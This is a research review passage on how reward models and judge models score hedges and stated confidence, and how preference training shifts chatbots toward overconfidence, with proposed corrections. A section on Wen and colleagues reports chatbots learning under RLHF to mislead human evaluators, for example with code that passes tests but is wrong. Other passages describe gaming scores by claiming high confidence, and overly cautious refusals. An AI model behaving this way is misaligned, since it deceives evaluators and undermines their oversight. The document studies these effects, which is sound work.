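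They didn't try this with certainty or hedging. A developer could look up the weight on overstated certainty the same way, but the result would be only as reliable as the judge's scoring of each item. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers reversed the meaning of written criteria and the judge often kept its verdict. A judge like that might score "overstates certainty" by its general impression of the reply.

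Gaebler and colleagues used a separate judge to rate how helpful the trained chatbots were. They told it not to lower the score for hedges and caveats, and to give 1 out of 3 to a reply offering only "vague gestures". These instructions avoid both the penalty on doubt and the reward for vagueness found in reward models. But the judge must also accept claims without checking them, so a confident, made-up answer can score 3, while an honest "I don't know" would presumably score 0 because the user gets nothing.

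### Judges that reward hedging everything

Correcting a judge's bias against hedging too far can reward chatbots for hedging everything. Suppose a judge takes off a point for each false claim stated as fact and ignores hedged claims. A reply with ten claims, two of them false, scores −2 if it states them all as fact and 0 if it hedges them all, the same as if it hedged only the two false ones. A chatbot usually can't identify exactly which of its claims are false, so the safest way to avoid losing points is to hedge them all. Readers then can't tell from the hedges which claims to check.

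The judge has to deduct points for needless hedging. If each hedge on a true claim loses half a point, the reply that hedges everything scores −4, the unhedged reply −2 and the selectively hedged reply 0. The training method ClaimDiff-RL penalises excess hedging. Gaebler and colleagues similarly score overly harsh and overly soft feedback as separate faults. A checklist that penalises overstated certainty would need a matching item for needless doubt.

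When nobody knows which claims are true, a judge can instead grade how well a reply expresses uncertainty. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives 2 out of 5 to a generic hedge such as "please consult a doctor" and 3 to a reply that names the source of the doubt, such as a missing chest X-ray. To score 5, a reply must separate established, probable, possible and unresolved conclusions and, where relevant, suggest a proportionate next step. Under this rubric, a chatbot could not earn full marks with a stock disclaimer, but training might teach it to attach a plausible reason to every doubt.

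### Judges in other languages

EMBER covers only English. Multilingual tests of judges have concentrated on other weaknesses, but their results suggest that a penalty on hedges would vary between languages. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026), even the two steadiest judges changed about one verdict in nine when the same comparison appeared in Chinese instead of English. In *BabelJudge* (2026), replies padded in the same way fooled a small Qwen model at a rate of 0.075 in English and 0.250 in Hindi.

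*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges with human preferences in seven languages and found that the ranking of the judges changed with the wording of the prompt. Asking for written reasons did not reliably bring the judges closer to human preferences, and judges could give reasons that fitted their own verdicts while disagreeing with the human choice. In Japanese, where people often hedge out of courtesy, a judge that interprets hedges as English speakers do could mark down ordinary politeness.

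### Whether people grade the same way

EMBER also tested people. Nine proficient English speakers, in three groups of three, graded the same 100 answers against a reference. One group saw the answers in plain form, one saw them strengthened and one saw them hedged. Accuracy was 87.3% for the plain and strengthened answers and 87.0% for the hedged ones, a difference of one judgement out of 300 per group. The paper concludes that people, unlike judge models, are not influenced by the markers.

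A test this small could easily miss a difference of a few points, and people agreed with one another somewhat less about hedged answers (0.68 against 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). More importantly, the participants had the right answer in front of them and only had to check for a match. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment had no answer key, and they reported fewer errors in assertive replies. The two results are compatible if tone influences people mainly when they can't easily tell whether an answer is right.

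Most judge models in one test favored markdown formatting more strongly than people did. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared replies with identical content in plain prose and in markdown, which adds headings and bullet points. Two people preferred the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while four of five judge models preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. The fifth, GPT-4o, preferred it 53% of the time.

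Testing whether judges also exaggerate a human dislike of hedges would require a similar comparison, in which people and judges choose between the same hedged and plain replies without an answer key. EMBER left people out of its pairwise test because differences in what they know would have made the results vary, but the raters who label preference pairs also differ in what they know.

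## Training experiments: how the scoring changes a model's wording

Scores from a reward model or judge model affect what users read only if a developer trains a chatbot on those scores. Training can turn a slight preference among raters into something the chatbot does almost every time, but a strong bias in a reward model can also have no visible effect on the chatbot.

### How training amplifies a slight preference

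Suppose raters reject the hedged reply 55% of the time when the two replies are otherwise equally good. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the scores is

ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20

If a chatbot hedges in 30% of its replies before training, the odds of a hedge are 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43. At the theoretical end point, training multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(score / β). With β = 0.1, a plain reply that scores 0.20 higher than a hedged one gains a factor of e^(0.20 / 0.1) = 7.4 over it. The odds of a hedge fall to 0.43 / 7.4 = 0.058, so the chatbot hedges in about 5.5% of its replies.

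With β = 1 the chatbot would still hedge in 26% of cases, and with β = 0.05 in fewer than 1%, though the raters' opinion is the same. Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying all of a reward model's scores by some number has the same effect as dividing β by that number. A reward model that ranks every pair of replies correctly but exaggerates the gaps between their scores will therefore push the chatbot further than the raters' choices warrant.

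Training also removes useful hedges. Suppose the chatbot gets a third of its questions wrong, and hedges on half of those answers and a fifth of the right ones, which again makes 30% overall. After the same training, it hedges on about 12% of its wrong answers and 3% of its right ones. A hedge is now a slightly better warning, since 65% of hedged answers are wrong, up from 56%. But 88% of the wrong answers have no hedge. A study that measured only how reliable the remaining hedges are would report an improvement.

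Developers usually stop training well before this end point, and the calculation assumes that every hedge lowers the score by the same amount. It shows how much a small preference could change a model's wording, but experiments are needed to measure how much it does.

### Hedging before and after preference training

Zhou and colleagues also compared three OpenAI models related to GPT-3 at different stages of training. One had only learned to predict text, one had also trained on instructions, and one had gone through RLHF. All three answered the same multiple-choice questions, mostly with prompts that asked for some sign of certainty. The two models without RLHF produced more hedges than strengtheners, while the RLHF model did the opposite. Meta's Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its base and chat versions, but the chat version had gone through both instruction training and RLHF,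 so that comparison can't separate their effects.

The evidence that RLHF caused the reversal therefore comes mainly from two GPT-3 models. OpenAI trained both, and the researchers couldn't control what else changed between them.

The rise in strengtheners is also odd, because raters in the preference datasets slightly favoured plain text over strengthened text. The prompts may explain it, because a model that has to signal its certainty can't make a plain statement and must use either a strengthener or a hedge. The OpenAssistant reward model scored strengtheners well above hedges, so a chatbot trained on similar scores would choose the strengthener, even though a plain statement would have scored higher than either. Nobody has tested this explanation on the GPT-3 models.

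Six of the nine public models that Zhou and colleagues tested used significantly more strengtheners than hedges. Claude 2 was more balanced, and two of the smaller models, Llama 2 7B and Claude Instant, used more hedges than strengtheners.

How often a model expresses certainty or doubt also depends heavily on the prompt. With the standard exam prompt, 5% of answers contained any marker of either. When the prompt asked the model to explain its thinking step by step, 16% did, and when it asked for a level of certainty, 65% did. With prompts that asked only for certainty, 24% of answers contained a strengthener and 15% a hedge. Asking for step-by-step reasoning as well raised the share with hedges to 20% and left strengtheners at 24%. A comparison between training stages therefore means little unless every stage gets the same prompts, as it did here.

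### Other possible causes

Training a model to reason could also make a chatbot sound too sure. Many developers now do this by giving one point for a correct final answer and nothing otherwise. This scoring doesn't depend on raters' preferences, but it favours guessing over "I don't know", which never earns the point. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model this way on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, then tested it on six other question sets. They asked it to state its confidence and measured the *calibration error*. To do this, they grouped answers by stated confidence, found the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averaged the gaps, so 0 is perfect. On the six new sets, the error rose from 0.40 before training to 0.46 after it, while accuracy barely changed. For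 a second model, trained on maths problems, the error on unfamiliar questions rose from 0.45 to 0.49.

Training with a reward model that penalises hedges does not always raise a chatbot's confidence. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, with the Llama-based Skywork reward model, which penalised hedges heavily in tests by Fein and colleagues. After 600 training steps, the chatbot's average stated confidence had gone from 81% to 80%, and its calibration error from 0.26 to 0.25.

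Several things could have hidden an effect. The training was short, and Meta had already tuned the model to follow instructions, which may have removed most of its hedges. The test also measured the probability the chatbot gave when asked, which may not change when its use of phrases like "I think" does. Lamparth and colleagues contrast their result with preliminary evidence from Hosking and colleagues that RLHF makes replies more assertive, but that evidence comes from comparing models with different starting points and training data.

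Both of these newer experiments used small open models. No published study seems to have repeated the GPT-3 comparison on a family of large models from 2025 or 2026. It is unclear how much of any overconfidence in those models comes from raters' dislike of doubt and how much from training that rewards lucky guesses.

### When the reward model scores a stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether the reward model's bias carries over to the chatbot, then tried to remove it. They first asked two chatbots, before and after preference training, to answer common-sense questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. One was trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm for training a chatbot on a reward model's scores, and the other with DPO. The ratings were spread over much of the scale before preference training and clustered near the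 top afterwards.

To find out why, Leng and colleagues took about 3,000 preference pairs from RewardBench and added a line such as "Confidence: 8" to the replies. High confidence ratings were random whole numbers from 7 to 10, and low ones from 0 to 3. The table shows what three models preferred. The third row shows the model from the second row after a correction. The last row shows a chatbot trained with DPO, whose own probabilities imply a score for any reply.

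| Model | Picks the better reply, no confidence stated | Picks the better reply when it states low confidence and the worse one high | Prefers high confidence on the better reply | Prefers high confidence on the worse reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM reward model | 92% | 41% | 97% | 87% |
| Llama 3 reward model | 83% | 48% | 97% | 94% |
| Llama 3 reward model, recalibrated | 82% | 69% | 64% | 38% |
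| Tulu 2 chatbot (DPO) | 75% | 64% | 60% | 59% |

A single line of text was enough to make ArmoRM choose the worse reply more than half the time. Favouring high confidence on a good reply is reasonable, but the uncorrected models favoured it almost as strongly on a bad one, so claiming a high number helped a reply whether it was good or bad. The DPO chatbot had a much weaker preference for high confidence, though it distinguished even less between good and bad replies.

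#### Two corrections

For the recalibrated reward model, Leng and colleagues copied each reply in a set of preference pairs, gave one copy high confidence and the other low, and trained the existing reward model further to minimise

loss = −log σ(better reply, high − better reply, low) − log σ(worse reply, low − worse reply, high)

Each phrase in brackets stands for the reward model's score for that version of the reply. The loss shrinks when the model scores the high-confidence version of the preferred reply above the low-confidence version, and does the opposite for the rejected reply. No one has to know which answers are right, because the method uses the raters' choice as a stand-in for correctness. But if raters preferred a confident mistake, the method trains the reward model to score that mistake higher when it is worded more confidently.

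The other correction leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training:

new score = r + 2 × (r − average) × (c − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the reply without its confidence line, c is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, and the average is a running mean of recent scores. Suppose the average is 1.0.

| Reply | Score without the confidence line | Stated confidence | New score |
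|---|---|---|---|
| Good and sure | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Good and unsure | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Poor and unsure | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Poor and sure | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

This is the ideal order that Fein and colleagues derived for hedged and direct answers. The formula produces this order because it simplifies to average + 2c × (r − average), so higher confidence raises the score of a better-than-average reply and lowers the score of a worse-than-average one.

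The method also has a weakness, because the chatbot's stated confidence works as a stake in a bet, and the best stake is everything or nothing. If a reply has a 60% chance of beating the average, with as much to gain as to lose, the chatbot does best by claiming total confidence. The method therefore rewards a chatbot for telling its good replies from its poor ones, but not for reporting 60% confidence when that is the true chance.

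#### What the corrections achieved

Leng and colleagues tested both corrections on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using six question sets and two types of prompt, one asking for a direct answer and the other for reasoning first. The table gives simple averages over these 24 combinations.

| Training | Calibration error | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.378 | 56.7% |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.362 | 59.4% |
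| Ordinary PPO, with some prompts asking for confidence | 0.388 | 59.2% |
| PPO with the recalibrated reward model | 0.307 | 59.9% |
| PPO with adjusted scores | 0.298 | 59.7% |

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but in their own results the calibration error fell in 13 of the 24 combinations and rose in 11. Confidence may have gone up, as their first experiment suggests, but accuracy went up too.

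Calibration suffered more clearly when a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence rating and the uncorrected reward model scored the replies. For Llama 3, this raised calibration error above its starting level in nine of twelve combinations. The result is consistent with the null result from Lamparth and colleagues, whose training prompts came from a general chat dataset. A reward model can only shape wording that the chatbot produces during training, so its bias towards stated confidence may have little effect unless the prompts ask for confidence.

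Both corrections lowered calibration error compared with ordinary PPO, the adjusted scores in all 24 combinations and the recalibrated reward model in 23, without a loss of accuracy on average. On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation scored out of 10, the Llama 3 chatbots scored 8.05 with the recalibrated reward model, 7.87 with adjusted scores and 8.00 with ordinary PPO. A version of the method for DPO cut calibration error on TruthfulQA from 0.29 to 0.10 when Mistral answered directly.

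An average error of 0.30 is still very large. The chatbots also got only modestly better at separating their right answers from their wrong ones. With adjusted scores, a standard measure of this improved in 16 of the 24 combinations and fell in the other eight. Part of the gain must therefore come from lower confidence on all answers, which helps any overconfident model. The experiments used only confidence ratings out of 10, so they don't show whether the corrected chatbots would also write "I think" more often when nobody asks how sure they are.

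### Whether training makes wrong answers more convincing

Readers notice fewer errors in assertive replies, so a chatbot could in principle raise its score by making its mistakes sound better. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that this happens under a standard training procedure. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether outputs produced by a model before and after RLHF were correct. The model answered questions about long stories in one task and wrote programs in the other.

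RLHF did not make the models more accurate at either task, but it made people worse at catching mistakes. Wen and colleagues found that the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that people accept as right, rose by 24.1% on the story questions and 18.3% on the programs. For the programs, this may be partly because the trained model wrote partly incorrect code that still passed the tests people had devised for it, was harder to read, and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for.

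In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found what they consider major bugs. In the story task, the reward model was never given the story. The chatbot was given only the first part, which they estimate was too short to settle the answer to about 88% of the training questions. Neither model had much chance of learning which answers were right, so there was little to reward besides persuasive argument. When the researchers re-ran the original set-up, the trained chatbot picked the same answer letter about 98% of the time and argued for it.

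They then gave both models the whole story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and asked the chatbot to reason before answering instead of afterwards. Training now raised accuracy to over 70%, whereas the original set-up had slightly lowered it. In a further run, they kept the new model and prompts but cut the stories short again. Accuracy stayed only a little above chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the chatbot couldn't learn to answer correctly, while the new model or prompts were enough to stop its accuracy from falling.

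Wen and colleagues replied that the gaps were deliberate. People who evaluate answers often have no time to read the source, and a reward model without the story simulates this. The argument is a fair defence of hiding the story from the reward model, since raters of ordinary chat seldom check a reply against a long document, but it is weaker for the chatbot. With most of the story hidden, the chatbot doesn't know most of the facts it could report honestly or misrepresent.

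In their critique, Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with people, and they retrained models for only one version of the story task. For the programming task, they found that training had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not test how much this mattered. They also accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The experiment by Wen and colleagues is therefore poor evidence of how strongly ordinary preference training has this effect. Together, the two sets of results suggest that training improves an answer's substance when the scoring can detect it, and otherwise improves the presentation. Neither group counted hedges, so we can only guess whether hedging played a role in these results.

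### Correcting one bias can feed another

Scoring that marks down a feature may also change features that nobody meant to touch. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. Their example starts with the common complaint that reward models favour long replies. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on the adjusted score

new score = reward model's score − λ × (length in tokens) / 100

A token is a word or part of a word, and λ sets the size of the penalty. At λ = 8, the penalty for a ten-token hedge would be 0.8 points, regardless of how the reward model scored it. The researchers trained four copies of the chatbot at each setting and averaged the results.

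| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of reply (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Right answers, multiple choice | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Right answers, open trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the replies and looks successful if judged only by length and multiple-choice accuracy. On open questions, however, accuracy fell by 15 points while confidence rose by four, so most of the rise in calibration error comes from the fall in accuracy. The main problem is that the chatbot's confidence didn't drop when its answers got worse.

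Lamparth and colleagues suspect that a length penalty removes hedges and that reward models treat their absence as greater confidence, but they did not count hedges or test whether the chatbot had come to rely on sounding sure. Results also varied a good deal across the four copies. At λ = 8, the plausible range for accuracy on the open questions runs from 29% to 52%, and at λ = 4 the changes could be due to chance.

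Training can also make a model more cautious. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Miao and colleagues in which the same kind of length penalty, applied with a different reward model, led to overly cautious refusals. Correcting a bias towards length could therefore make a chatbot too sure of itself or too timid, depending on what else the reward model scores highly.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that a corrected reward model's scores on a fixed set of replies can't show whether the correction removed a bias or moved it elsewhere, even if the testers know the true quality of every reply. They construct four starting chatbots for which the same corrected reward model looks identical on the test set but produces four different outcomes after training. This can happen because a trained chatbot writes replies unlike those in the test set. They recommend training a chatbot on the corrected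 scores, even briefly, and reporting how the length, confidence and flattery of its replies change. They reviewed 30 published methods and found too little reported evidence to confirm that any of them had removed a bias cleanly.

Two proposed fixes for a bias against hedging are to swap the labels of pairs in which a hedged reply lost and to delete the hedging direction from a reward model. Each corrects a single feature. The deletion method has been tested with a chatbot only for length. Lamparth and colleagues had a small Llama model write 64 replies to each prompt, then used five reward models to choose the best reply, with and without the length direction. The choices made without it won 51.5% to 54.4% of length-adjusted comparisons for four reward models and 46.2% for the AllenAI model. A similar test for hedging would have to check whether a chatbot starts to hedge everything once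 it no longer loses points for expressing doubt.

### Paying for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues changed what the chatbot earns, using the combined score for correctness and confidence from the section on judge models:

reward = y − (q − y)²

As before, y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right. The expected reward is then

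p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The expected score is highest, at p², when the chatbot's stated confidence q equals p, its true chance of being right. Among honest statements, answers that are more likely to be right therefore score higher on average.

Without the y at the front of the formula, an honest chatbot expects a score of −p(1 − p), which is −0.21 for an answer with a 70% chance of being right. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0, which is better. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded calibration alone, encourage this trick. A logarithmic penalty for the confidence part would cause the same problem even with the y, because an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would expect 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is also below 0.

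To create real uncertainty, they trained on questions with some or all of the necessary paragraphs removed.

| Training | Right answers | Calibration error | Right answers, six other sets | Calibration error, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

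The new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions, with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, it halved the error to 0.21, which is still substantial. Damani and colleagues note that the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

They also tested how much a prompt alone could do. When they told the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its error on familiar questions fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even when they told it to skip that analysis. Zhou and colleagues found that instructions can make a chatbot express doubt, but here instructions did little to make the stated confidence more accurate. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same kind of reward and also uses the confidence that a model expresses while reasoning.

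This reward always favours guessing over saying "I don't know", which scores zero. Even an answer with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.01 if the chatbot states that chance honestly. Training should therefore produce chatbots that guess and attach a low number, which is useful to careful readers but could be dangerous for those who skip the number. The method also needs a known right answer for every training question, which excludes most of the advice and conversation where raters penalise hedges. A chatbot that writes "40%" when asked for its confidence may still leave out "I'm not sure" in ordinary prose.

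### Penalising hedges that go too far

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) approaches the problem from the opposite side. It trains models to write long descriptions of images, and its scoring deducts points for false claims. A model can avoid false claims by writing "possibly a dog" or "red or orange", so the method multiplies the score by a penalty:

R ← R × exp(−c × max(0, n_amb − n_free))

Here R is the score, n_amb is the number of vague or either-or phrases in the description, n_free is an allowance that grows with the description's length, and c sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose c is 0.1, the allowance is two and a description contains six such phrases. The penalty multiplies its score by e^(−0.4) = 0.67, so higher-scoring descriptions lose more points. One scoring 0.9 drops to 0.60, and one scoring 0.3 drops to 0.20.

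The experiments show why some check of this kind is necessary. When a judge model gave each description an overall score, training reduced false claims, but the descriptions became much shorter and left out more of the image. Scoring individual claims made this trade-off adjustable. With equal weight on all errors, descriptions averaged 2.18 false claims and 0.49 missing facts. With extra weight on severe errors, they averaged 1.32 and 0.92. These figures exclude the penalty on vague phrases, so weighting severe errors more heavily made the model say less even without that penalty.

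The allowance counts phrases whether or not the doubt is justified. The judge in *ClaimDiff-RL* can see the image and marks a hedge as an error only when the image supports a definite claim. The phrase count is there to catch what the judge misses. In a chat about medicine or law, there may be no equivalent of the image to check against, which would leave only the count. A chatbot with seven good reasons for doubt would then be penalized as much as one that adds "possibly" seven times out of habit.

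The reward used by Damani and colleagues doesn't need a limit on hedging, because needless doubt lowers the score and warranted doubt raises it. For example, a right answer with a stated confidence of 40% loses 0.36 points. This makes the reward the better remedy where developers can check the answers. Where they can't, a limit may stop a chatbot from hedging everything, but it doesn't help the chatbot decide which claims to hedge.
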